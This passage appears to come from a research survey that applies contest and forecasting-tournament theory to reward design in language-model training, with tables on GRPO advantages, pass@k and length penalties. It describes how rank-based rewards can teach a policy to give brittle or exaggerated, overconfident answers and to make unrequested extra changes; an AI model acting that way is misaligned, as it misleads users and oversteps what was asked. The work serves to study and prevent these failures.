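2. The expected prize must rise in a straight line with the result. If it curved upward over some range, a contestant could gain by swapping a middling result for a gamble between the two ends. If it curved downward, the reverse swap would pay.
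3. A result of 0 always comes last and earns v₁, and the highest possible result always comes first and earns vₙ. By symmetry, each contestant expects the average prize, so a result of m must earn that too. This puts the highest result at m · n(vₙ − v₁)/V, where V is the sum of the prizes after subtracting v₁ from each.
4. A result at quantile p, meaning one that exceeds a fraction p of the distribution, beats each rival with probability p. The chance of beating exactly i of the n − 1 rivals is therefore binomial, which gives another expression for the expected prize.

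Setting the two expressions equal gives the result at each quantile:

Q(p) = (m · n / V) · Σ (vᵢ₊₁ − v₁) · C(n − 1, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ⁱ

The sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1, and C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to pick i rivals. With eight contestants, the sum simplifies to 8mp⁷ if only the best earns a prize, 2mp if prizes rise in equal steps, and (8/7)m(1 − (1 − p)⁷) if all but the worst earn the same prize. Setting each expression equal to m/2 and solving for p gives the share of results below half the mean. In the first case, p⁷ = 1/16, so p = 0.673. The table gives the results for a mean of 10.

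| Who earns a prize | Results below 5 | Median | Highest result | Average best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best | 67% | 0.6 | 80 | 42.7 |
| Everyone, in equal steps by rank | 25% | 10 | 20 | 17.8 |
| All but the worst | 8% | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| (Sure result of 10, for comparison) | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If 5 is the standard for an acceptable result, rewarding only the best makes two thirds of results unacceptable without changing the average. It also makes the best of the eight nearly four times as good as under the rule that punishes only the worst. This risk-taking suits someone who needs one excellent design and can discard the other seven, but not someone who has to use a randomly chosen result.

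If only the best contestant earns a prize, the share of scores below half the mean also rises with group size, from 25% with two contestants to 50% with four, 67% with eight and 79% with sixteen. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that adding contestants increases the spread of scores if the number of prizes above the lowest stays the same.

They also prove that, in contests of a fixed size, spread depends on how unequal the prizes are after subtracting the lowest one. For example, suppose the prizes for four contestants are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the organizer moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one. The prizes look more equal, but contestants take more risk because they now lose less by coming last.

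### Laboratory tests of the equilibrium

Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a probability of 1%, on the whole numbers from 0 to 50. A marker on the number k used k points of a 900-point budget, so a distribution that used the whole budget had a mean of 9. A computer then drew a result from each student's distribution and awarded prizes by rank. Every student played 20 rounds in a fixed group under one prize schedule and was paid for one round picked at random.

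The table compares the predicted and observed standard deviations of the distributions, averaged over students and rounds. It also gives their skewness, which is positive when a distribution has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower one.

| Prizes, worst to best | Predicted spread | Observed spread | Predicted skewness | Observed skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
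| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

The five schedules for four contestants followed the predicted order on both measures, although two of the differences between neighboring schedules were not statistically significant. Adding two contestants to the two-person contest, without adding a second top prize, raised the spread from 6.2 to 9.2. Students took less risk than predicted under the most unequal schedules, so the theory predicted the order of the schedules better than the amount of risk.

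One prediction failed. Tripling the contest from one winner out of two to three out of six should have raised the spread from 5.2 to 6.8 by moving results from the middle toward both ends. The observed spread was slightly lower in the larger contest, though not significantly. Results near the mean became somewhat rarer, as predicted, but students in the larger contest also placed fewer markers on extremely high numbers.

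People also gamble in contests when gambling cannot help them. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave each of 192 students 100 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Students could bet any number of tokens on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying four times the bet, or ten times in one version. Whoever finished with the most tokens won the prize. The best strategy is always to bet nothing. Someone who bets less than each of three rivals wins whenever all three lose their lotteries, which happens 51% of the time.

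| Contestants | Feedback on the winner's total | Lottery multiplier | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 4 | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 4 | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 | 52.1 | 18% |

Students bet more when they had more rivals or got more news about winners. They also bet more after a round in which the winner had finished with a high total. Some students gradually learned to bet nothing, but those who never tried betting nothing raised their bets over time. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires risk.

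A policy trained on the same contest should not learn this mistake. Betting nothing gives at least as high a chance of winning as any other bet, whatever the rivals do, so an update based on average reward favors it. The students overweighted conspicuous successes, but a policy gradient also counts the gambles that lose.

### Penalties for coming last

*Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) proposes keeping the prize for first place and adding a penalty for last place. Taking more risk raises a contestant's chance of finishing first but also of finishing last, so the penalty offsets the incentive to gamble. By setting the prize and the penalty separately, the organizer can control effort and risk independently.

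The equilibrium formula shows how strong this effect can be. If six of eight contestants earn 1, the best earns 2 and the worst earns 0, 9% of results fall below half the mean, compared with 67% when only the best earns anything. With a mean of 10, the best of the eight results still averages 15.3. But the penalty has to be narrow. If the three lowest contestants all earn 0, the share of results below half the mean rises to 31%. Fang and colleagues prove the general result that widening the penalized group encourages risk. A contestant who is already likely to land in that group has little more to lose.

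Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, tested penalties on 237 people in Copenhagen who competed in groups of three. Participants could pay to raise their average result, which counted as effort, and pay separately to widen the spread of their results, each on a scale from 0 to 30. The prizes always totaled 360 Danish crowns.

| Prizes, best to worst | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted added spread | Observed added spread |
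|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

The winner-take-all prize produced the most spread, but not significantly more effort than the scheme with a single loser. The differences between schemes were much smaller than predicted. Participants bought spread even when it lowered their expected earnings, although they bought less with experience. Those who made the most effort also tended to buy the most spread, so an organizer who excluded the biggest risk-takers might also lose the hardest workers.

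*Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people chose only how much effort to make. Effort was highest when a top prize was combined with a bottom one. With only a top prize, many people gave up and made very little effort.

### Whether winner-take-all prizes increase effort

Some models favor sharper competition. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants choose their effort and any fair gamble around it that keeps output at or above zero. They find that a winner-take-all prize maximizes average effort for a wide range of cost functions. Without gambling, the same prize minimizes effort when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Gambling reverses this because contestants can occasionally reach a very high output without very high effort. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) likewise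 finds that allowing fair gambles can raise both effort and contestants' earnings.

These results seem to contradict Hvide's, but the models allow different gambles. Hvide's contestants can gamble to weaken the link between effort and winning, while those in the model by Kim and colleagues can use any gamble that leaves their average output equal to their effort. A prize split that maximizes effort can also be tied with others. When each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, Fang and colleagues find that average effort depends only on the per-contestant total of the prizes above the lowest. Splitting that total differently changes the spread but not the average effort, so an organizer who dislikes spread should prefer the more equal prizes.

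The case for equal prizes is even stronger if gambling itself tends to lower performance. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, study contestants who watch a randomly moving score and decide when to stop. If the score tends to drift slightly downward, a winner-take-all prize keeps them gambling so long that average performance can fall sharply. More equal prizes greatly reduce the worst of these losses. Winner-take-all is still best in every case they study if the organizer cares only about the top performer. But when the organizer cares about the fifth-best of ten contestants and gambling doesn't lower scores on average, the best scheme pays the top seven equally.

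### From prizes to training rewards

To apply these results to training, treat the outputs sampled for one prompt as the contestants. Suppose the policy can give three kinds of answer, which a grader marks out of ten, with 5 as the standard:

- A steady answer always gets 6.
- A bold answer gets 10 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, for an average of 4.4.
- A brittle answer gets 6.1 with a probability of 90% and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 5.5.

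The table gives the average reward for each kind of answer when the other seven samples in its group are steady. The last row gives the average advantage instead.

| Training signal | Steady | Bold | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's mark | 6 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Pass/fail at 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Pass/fail at 8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Best of eight gets 1, others 0 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
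| Grader's mark, full GRPO (advantage) | 0 | −1.06 | +2.12 |

When the reward is the grader's mark, subtracting the group mean leaves the steady answer ahead. This signal is neutral to risk because it is linear in the mark. A gamble with even odds of scoring 2 or 10 would average 6, the same as the steady answer, so training would favor neither. This neutrality applies only to risk in the reward, so training can still favor risk in quality if the reward is a curved or stepped function of quality. With a pass mark of 5, training favors caution here because the steady answer already passes. Raising the pass mark to 8 favors the bold answer, since only a gamble can then pass.

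A within-group win rate rises in equal steps with rank, as prizes do in the contest that puts 25% of results below half the mean. It rewards a brittle answer that is slightly better than its rivals nine times out of ten and useless the tenth. It doesn't reward symmetric spread, because a symmetric gamble around the same average beats a rival only half the time. Full GRPO also rewards the brittle answer, even when the reward is absolute, because a lone different sample again gets +2.65 or −2.65, however small the difference. The brittle answer may be the more worrying gamble for a developer, since a few spot checks are likely to miss the failures.

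Best-of-group rewards also favor the bold answer. When nearly all samples are steady, a bold answer is favored if its chance of success is above one in eight. If the reward were the grader's mark, that chance would have to be above one in two. If steady and bold answers are the only options and nothing limits how far the policy drifts, training on the best of eight replaces the steady answer completely. Average quality falls from 6 to 4.4 and 70% of answers miss the standard, while the average best of eight rises from 6 to about 9.5. Users benefit only if someone reliably picks the best of eight answers when the model is in use. If they see a single answer, they get lower quality on average.

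In the model by Fang and colleagues, adding the grader's mark to a rank-based reward does not make contestants indifferent to risk. The mean is fixed, so every gamble earns the same average from a linear reward, and risk-neutral contestants choose the same spread as before. In training, the mean can change, so the added mark penalizes gambles that lower average quality but not those that preserve it.

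### Rewards for at least one success

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes a test. Training on it differs from a contest because the whole group shares the reward, so one output's success does not come at another's expense. (A shared score is a tie, so plain GRPO would learn nothing from it, and the trainer needs another way to assign credit, such as Team-GRPO.)

If a policy passes a test with probability p, independently on each sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This always rises with p, so lowering the success rate on a single prompt never improves pass@k. Pass@k can reward spreading samples across several approaches when the policy cannot predict which one will work. For example, one method might solve 60% of a family of problems and another the remaining 40%, with nothing in the prompt to show which is needed.

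| Training objective | Best use of the first method | Single-sample success | Success within k samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@2 | 60% | 52% | 76% |
| Pass@8 | 51% | 50% | 99.6% |

The policy gives up some single-sample success so that its failures are less likely to coincide. This resembles the advice from Gaba and colleagues to reduce correlation with rivals when few can win, although here the samples share a reward instead of competing for it. The policy's methods become more varied, but not necessarily careless. However, a developer who trains on pass@8 and then shows users one answer gets the lower single-sample success without the benefit of multiple attempts.

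If the shared reward is the highest mark in the group instead of a pass, it does favor risk on a single prompt, even though no output competes with another. The best of eight bold answers gets about 9.5 on average, compared with 6 for the best of eight steady ones.

### Where a policy differs from a contestant

The theory assumes that contestants are risk-neutral. This fits a policy trained with a plain policy gradient better than it fits a person, because the training optimizes average reward and isn't affected by nerves or rules of thumb. The theory also assumes that all contestants use the same strategy, which is true of samples from one policy.

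The largest difference is that contestants in the model by Fang and colleagues have a fixed mean and can change only the spread of their results, while training can also raise a policy's average. If one answer is reliably better than the rest, rank rewards concentrate probability on it and leave no spread, as GRPO did with groups of two in Gao and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Risk-seeking can arise only when an output's score is uncertain, for instance because the policy can't check a fact, run its code or predict the grader.

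Bounded marks also limit the gambles available. In the winner-take-all equilibrium for eight contestants, the highest result is eight times the mean, which is impossible for a policy that averages 6 out of 10. Such a policy could score below 3 at most 57% of the time, so the figure of 67% cannot apply. Fang and colleagues consider it plausible that their comparisons between prize schedules still hold with an upper limit, but they have not proved it.

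The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Once all rivals use the equilibrium distribution, a sure result at the mean earns as much as any gamble within that distribution's range. There is therefore no pressure to keep the right mixture at the equilibrium, and a policy near it could drift or cycle. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy would also keep the spread closer to where it started.

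A developer can test the prediction by training two copies of a model on the same prompts. The first copy is rewarded only for the best output in each group, while the second copy's reward rises in equal steps with rank. After training, the developer samples many answers from each copy to new prompts, scores them with a grader not used in training, and compares the copies' average scores and shares of answers below the standard. Counting distinct answers would not be enough, because a policy can give many different answers of equal quality. If the theory is right, the first copy will have more answers below the standard at the same average quality, and the gap will grow with group size. In groups of two, the two rewards are identical, so any difference comes from noise in the training runs.

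## Predicting distorted probabilities when forecasters are ranked

A forecaster can gamble by stating a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. A strictly proper scoring rule makes this gamble lower the expected reward when the reward is the forecaster's own score. But when only the best score is rewarded, exaggerating often raises the chance of winning, so a policy trained that way could learn to state more confidence than its knowledge supports.

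### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared penalty in RLCR's reward. Here the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, a report of q has an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

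The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's unpredictability and is the same for every report. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A proper score is guaranteed to reward honest probabilities only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. A weather forecaster's bonus should therefore rise in proportion to the score instead of starting at a threshold. A prize for first place is also nonlinear, because it pays nothing until the forecaster outscores everyone else and doesn't increase with the score after that.

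### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a rival who knows this reports 0.7. The forecaster with the better Brier score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Report | Expected penalty | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 0.71 | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.2941 | 70% |

Any report above 0.7 beats an honest rival whenever the event happens. A report of 0.99 adds 0.0841 to the expected penalty, so it is less accurate than a report of 0.5 from someone who knows nothing, yet it wins 70% of the time. A report of 0.71 wins just as often and is almost as accurate as an honest one, but the rival can beat it with 0.72. The two keep raising their reports until both report 1. Each then wins half the time, as they would have if both had been honest, but their expected penalties have risen from 0.21 to 0.30. Neither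 gains by lowering their report, because a lower report wins only when the event doesn't happen.

The forecasters don't have to agree about the event. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes the event's probability is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 expects to win only 20% of the time. If that forecaster instead reports anything above 0.9, they expect to win 80% of the time.

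Real forecasters usually care about accuracy as well as rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters, each with a payoff that combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate reported probabilities toward 0 or 1.

A simple case shows how the exaggeration depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether or not the event happens. A report of q then wins with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If a win earns a bonus of b on top of the Brier score, the best report is

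q = p + b(p − ½)

up to the limits of 0 and 1. A bonus of 0.5 turns a belief of 0.7 into a report of 0.8, and a bonus of 1.5 turns it into 1. A belief of 0.5 stays where it is.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it, for instance by reading a report of 0.8 as a belief of 0.7. But with a bonus of 1.5, forecasters report 1 whenever their belief is 0.7 or more, so the decision maker can't tell those beliefs apart.

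### Many forecasters with the same information

With more forecasters, some of them do better by betting on the unlikely outcome. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a probability of 0.7. If seven report 1 and three report 0, each has a 10% chance of winning. Switching from 1 to 0 would lower a forecaster's chance to 7.5%, because four people would then share the prize, and switching from 0 to 1 would lower it to 8.75%. A forecaster who honestly reported 0.7 would never win, because someone else would always be exactly right.

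*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. When enough forecasters have the same beliefs, they report only 0 or 1 in equilibrium, and the fraction who choose each outcome approaches its true probability. The average of the ten reports above is 0.7, so someone who sees all ten can recover the probability. The winner's report alone reveals almost nothing about it, because the winner was lucky rather than well calibrated.

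If a policy is rewarded only when its sample has the best score in a group, its samples compete as these forecasters do. The theory predicts that the policy will give probabilities near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others. In this example, if 70% of its samples give a probability of 1 and the rest give 0, a user who sees one answer would get a confident forecast that is wrong 42% of the time.

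### Luck in large tournaments

Picking the top scorer can reward a less accurate forecaster even if everyone is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, randomly upward or downward, from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst.

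The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. But in a contest between two people, a contestant with no error beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of simulations.

Aldous explains the difference with a tournament in which every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster always gets a total penalty of 25. Someone who randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Someone who randomly reports 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected total of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among hundreds of such contestants, a few will score around 23 by luck.

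The paradox weakens when no contestant is nearly perfect. When errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. Aldous also notes that the model treats errors as independent, even though people who rely on the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Samples from one policy probably share even more of their errors, which would reduce the effect of this kind of luck.

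### When the favorite hedges

Exaggerating probabilities helps a forecaster who needs luck, but a forecaster who is far ahead wants to avoid bad luck. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities closer to 0.5 than the ones they believe.

Suppose one forecaster knows that the likelier outcome of each of 100 independent events has a probability of 0.7, while the rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. The rivals' total penalty is always 25. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 0.7, the expected total penalty is 21, and the forecaster wins if fewer than 40 events have the less likely outcome, which happens 97.9% of the time. Reporting 0.6 raises the expected penalty to 22, but the forecaster then wins if fewer than 45 events have the less likely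 outcome, which happens 99.9% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues prove that forecasters can still misreport their probabilities however many events there are, if the gap in knowledge is large enough. Some researchers had assumed that forecasters would become honest as the number of events grew. MacKay gives a real example of misreporting from a World Cup prediction tournament in the mathematics department at the University of York. While leading with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been copying throughout.

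Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters report almost honestly even when ranked, if they are closely matched and uncertain enough about each other's reports, because each one's chance of winning is then roughly proportional to their score. They expect exaggeration to return among larger groups of skilled forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They also conjecture that the best forecaster will usually win when there are many events, even if the reports are distorted.

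Samples from the same policy have equal skill, so none has an advantage to protect by hedging. Hedging is more plausible when a policy is rewarded for beating a weaker fixed model on total score over many questions. If such a policy becomes more cautious, it has not necessarily become better calibrated.

### Naming one winner without rewarding exaggeration

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honest reporting strictly best for every forecaster, so they use a lottery. It builds on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), in which each forecaster receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster's report cannot change the others' scores, so subtracting their average preserves the incentive to be honest.

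The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, turns this difference into a chance of winning. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is 1 minus the Brier penalty. These probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1. In the earlier contest against a rival who reports 0.7, a report of 0.99 now wins 45.8% of the time and an honest one 50%.

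However, the lottery often fails to pick the most accurate forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. When there are several events, a second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that one event carries no information about the others.

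I-ELF can need a very large number of events to pick the better forecaster reliably. If one of two forecasters has no error and the other has an error of 0.1, the better one wins each lottery with a probability of only 0.505. After 100 events, I-ELF picks the better forecaster about 54% of the time, while choosing the highest total score does so 87% of the time in Aldous's simulation of honest forecasters. I-ELF needs about 27,000 events to reach 95%.

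A developer can train on the score difference directly, because training doesn't require picking a winner. GRPO without division by the standard deviation already does this, so it doesn't encourage exaggeration when the reward is proper.

Dividing by the standard deviation does encourage distorted probabilities. Suppose seven of eight samples give an event its true probability of 0.7 and one gives 0.8. Without the division, the exaggerated report has an average advantage of about −0.009. With the division, the lone different report again gets +2.65 if the event happens and −2.65 if it doesn't, for an average of +1.06. Over many such questions, full GRPO would push the policy toward reporting 1, even though the underlying reward is proper. Witkowski and colleagues describe a similar problem with dividing each score by the forecasters' total. Because that total differs between outcomes, the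 division biases reports toward the less likely one.

### Competition and evidence gathering

Ranking might also change how much information forecasters gather before predicting. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, tested this on 400 students at Florida State University. Each student saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, and had to predict the majority color. They could turn over between 5 and 15 cards first, but had only 100 turns for a whole block of predictions, so checking more cards meant making fewer predictions. The score was the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones.

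In the noncompetitive version, students earned $1.50 per point. In the competitive version, the top scorer in each group of five earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the others $1.50. Some students also learned how many cards their groupmates had turned over, what they had scored, or both. Everyone played a first block with noncompetitive pay and no information about others. The table gives the average number of predictions in the second block. A higher number means that students gathered less evidence for each prediction.

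| Information about groupmates | Noncompetitive | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Cards turned over | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Scores | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| Both | 12.5 | 13.5 |

Competition had no reliable effect on average. After adjusting for each student's choices and luck in the first block, Brookins and colleagues found that competition without information about groupmates reduced the number of predictions by 1.15, so students gathered more evidence, though this result is statistically weak (p = 0.092). Competition with information about groupmates increased the number of predictions by 0.98 (p = 0.011), so students gathered less evidence.

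Turning over five cards, the minimum, was the best choice in this game for a risk-neutral player under both pay schemes. It gave a correct prediction only 71% of the time, but 20 such predictions earned an expected 8.3 points, compared with fewer than 7 for checking all 15 cards each time.

A policy that can search or run tests before answering faces a similar choice, but its samples normally cannot see each other's methods or scores. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect ranking alone to make a policy check less. How much the reward penalizes checking may matter more.

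### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Forecasters respond to these incentives in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The winner had modeled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

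In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus as they operated at the time. They simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others for a place in the top three. The forecaster placed 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once the tournament had about ten questions.

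Another simulation compared four kinds of forecaster on ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random did best. Honest forecasters of the same skill did worst, behind even unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky.

A scoring rule can also encourage distortion without any ranking. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime during which they had a forecast in place. Early forecasts therefore counted for more if the question closed early. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. An early forecast counts in full if the event happens but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't, so the best initial report is 74%. They propose dividing by the planned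 lifetime instead, which makes the rule proper.

Comparing forecasters with each other also discouraged them from sharing information. One top-ten forecaster on Metaculus said they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A forecaster could also improve their relative score by creating fake accounts that made bad predictions. GRPO creates a similar incentive when rewards depend on the whole group.

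Sempere and Lawsen compare a badly chosen scoring rule to a failure of outer alignment in AI, in which the training objective differs from what the designers want. They compare forecasters who pursue something other than their score, such as a prize or a reputation, to a failure of inner alignment, in which the trained system pursues something other than the training objective. They acknowledge that the comparison is partial, because platforms give incentives to people who already have goals, whereas training shapes a model from scratch.

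They also argue that bad incentives can distort forecasts even when nobody sets out to exploit them. People who happen to exaggerate may rise in the rankings, and others may gradually learn from their own scores to exaggerate too. A policy learns more like this than by deliberate strategy, because a policy gradient reinforces whatever earned more reward, whether or not the model represents the contest.

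## Testing for perfectionism

Training can also reinforce extra work on an output that was already good enough. Suppose a user asks two coding agents to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. One agent changes three lines, runs the tests and stops. The other makes the same change, reruns the tests ten times, rewrites a neighboring function and adds a feature that nobody requested. An agent that regularly behaves like this shows perfectionism, meaning that it keeps spending effort or making changes after its output meets the standard. The word describes behavior, not motive, and a developer can measure it in four ways:

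- Effort after passing is the share of steps or tokens that come after the output first meets the standard.
- Unrequested changes are the parts of an output that someone could remove without losing anything the user asked for.
- Needless length or checking is text that neither corrects the answer nor tells the user anything useful.
- Failure to stop means making further changes after the user has said that the result is good enough.

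### Why passing may not end the pressure

When rewards are graded, an acceptable answer can start to lose probability as the policy's average reward rises, as the plain rice answer did. *AWM* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long documents, describes the same shift. Among correct answers, its reward favors those backed by useful notes over those with poor notes. Training may not penalize the poor notes while most samples fail, but it does once better samples are common. The pressure to improve therefore doesn't stop at a fixed level of quality unless the method adds a threshold, as CoRPO does.

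A pass/fail reward would avoid punishing acceptable outputs, because outputs that all pass would tie. But developers often add small rewards for format, length or style, and these break the tie. For example, eight correct answers might each earn 1, with three of them earning a 0.01 bonus for including an extra check.

| Answer | Reward | All eight correct, mean subtracted | All eight correct, full GRPO | One of the others wrong, full GRPO |
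|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, extra check | 1.01 | +0.006 | +1.29 | +0.40 |
| Correct, no extra check | 1.00 | −0.004 | −0.77 | +0.37 |
| Wrong | 0 | none | none | −2.65 |

If one answer in the group is wrong, every correct answer gets a positive advantage and the bonus hardly matters. If all the answers are correct, the advantages depend entirely on the bonus, and even a bonus of 0.0001 would produce the same full GRPO advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this result for groups whose answers all agree, and notes that they may all agree on a wrong answer. Ordinary reward maximization would also favor the extra check, but much less strongly, as it did with the near-tied answers scored 0.80 and 0.81.

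All-correct groups become common as the policy improves. If it solves a problem half the time, 0.4% of groups of eight are all correct. At a success rate of 90%, 43% are, and at 99%, 92% are.

A larger bonus can penalize correct answers even in mixed groups. *GDEPO* (2026) proves this for rewards that combine correctness with other criteria. For example, if six correct answers earn the bonus, one correct answer does not, and one answer is wrong, the correct answer without the bonus falls below the group mean once the bonus exceeds one sixth.

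*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes secondary rewards taking over in this way. When every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, rewards for length or format dominate the advantages. Training may then penalize correct answers for being longer and reward wrong ones for being shorter. Wang and colleagues therefore used pass/fail rewards where possible, but did not test the effect separately. On geometry problems, their GRPO run with pass/fail rewards reached 50.8% accuracy and a variant with a length penalty reached 49.1%. The variant also differed in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the gap.

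### Pressure toward shorter answers

A bonus for extra checks would encourage perfectionism, but a length penalty discourages it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply each reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

If every answer in the group is correct, the longest gets the lowest reward. For small α, each answer's advantage is roughly proportional to how far its length falls below the average, so a correct answer that is longer than average gets a negative advantage however small the penalty is.

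Even a correct answer of average length can earn less than its group's average reward, which gives it a negative advantage. Suppose α is 0.33, half the other answers are half the average length, and the rest are one and a half times the average. The shorter answers earn 0.858 and the longer ones 0.669, which average 0.764, while an answer of average length earns 0.752. Li and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every answer earns the top reward. They also choose α so that, in nearly all the remaining groups, a top-scoring answer of average length would not get a negative advantage.

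They also tested an earlier penalty that divides an answer's excess length by the spread of lengths in its group. On easy problems the lengths are similar, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess. After 800 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 87.2% on MATH500, a set of math problems, and used 5,788 tokens per answer. With the penalty at a weight of 0.2, it scored 60.5% and used 1,265 tokens. At a weight of 0.01, it scored only 76.0% and used 1,349. *APR* (2026) suggests that reducing the weight may help so little because the weight nearly cancels in groups where every answer is correct.

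The next table compares plain GRPO with GR³, the method that Li and colleagues propose. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens. The plain GRPO reward came from checking answers for the math tests and from a reward model for the chat tests.

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (hard math), 7B | 52.4 / 13,213 | 57.1 / 11,079 | 60.1 / 7,923 |
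| MATH500, 7B | 92.1 / 3,994 | 92.1 / 5,006 | 94.0 / 1,764 |
| Arena-Hard (chat), 8B | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval (chat), 4B | 40.1 / 737 | 33.9 / 1,993 | 44.1 / 859 |

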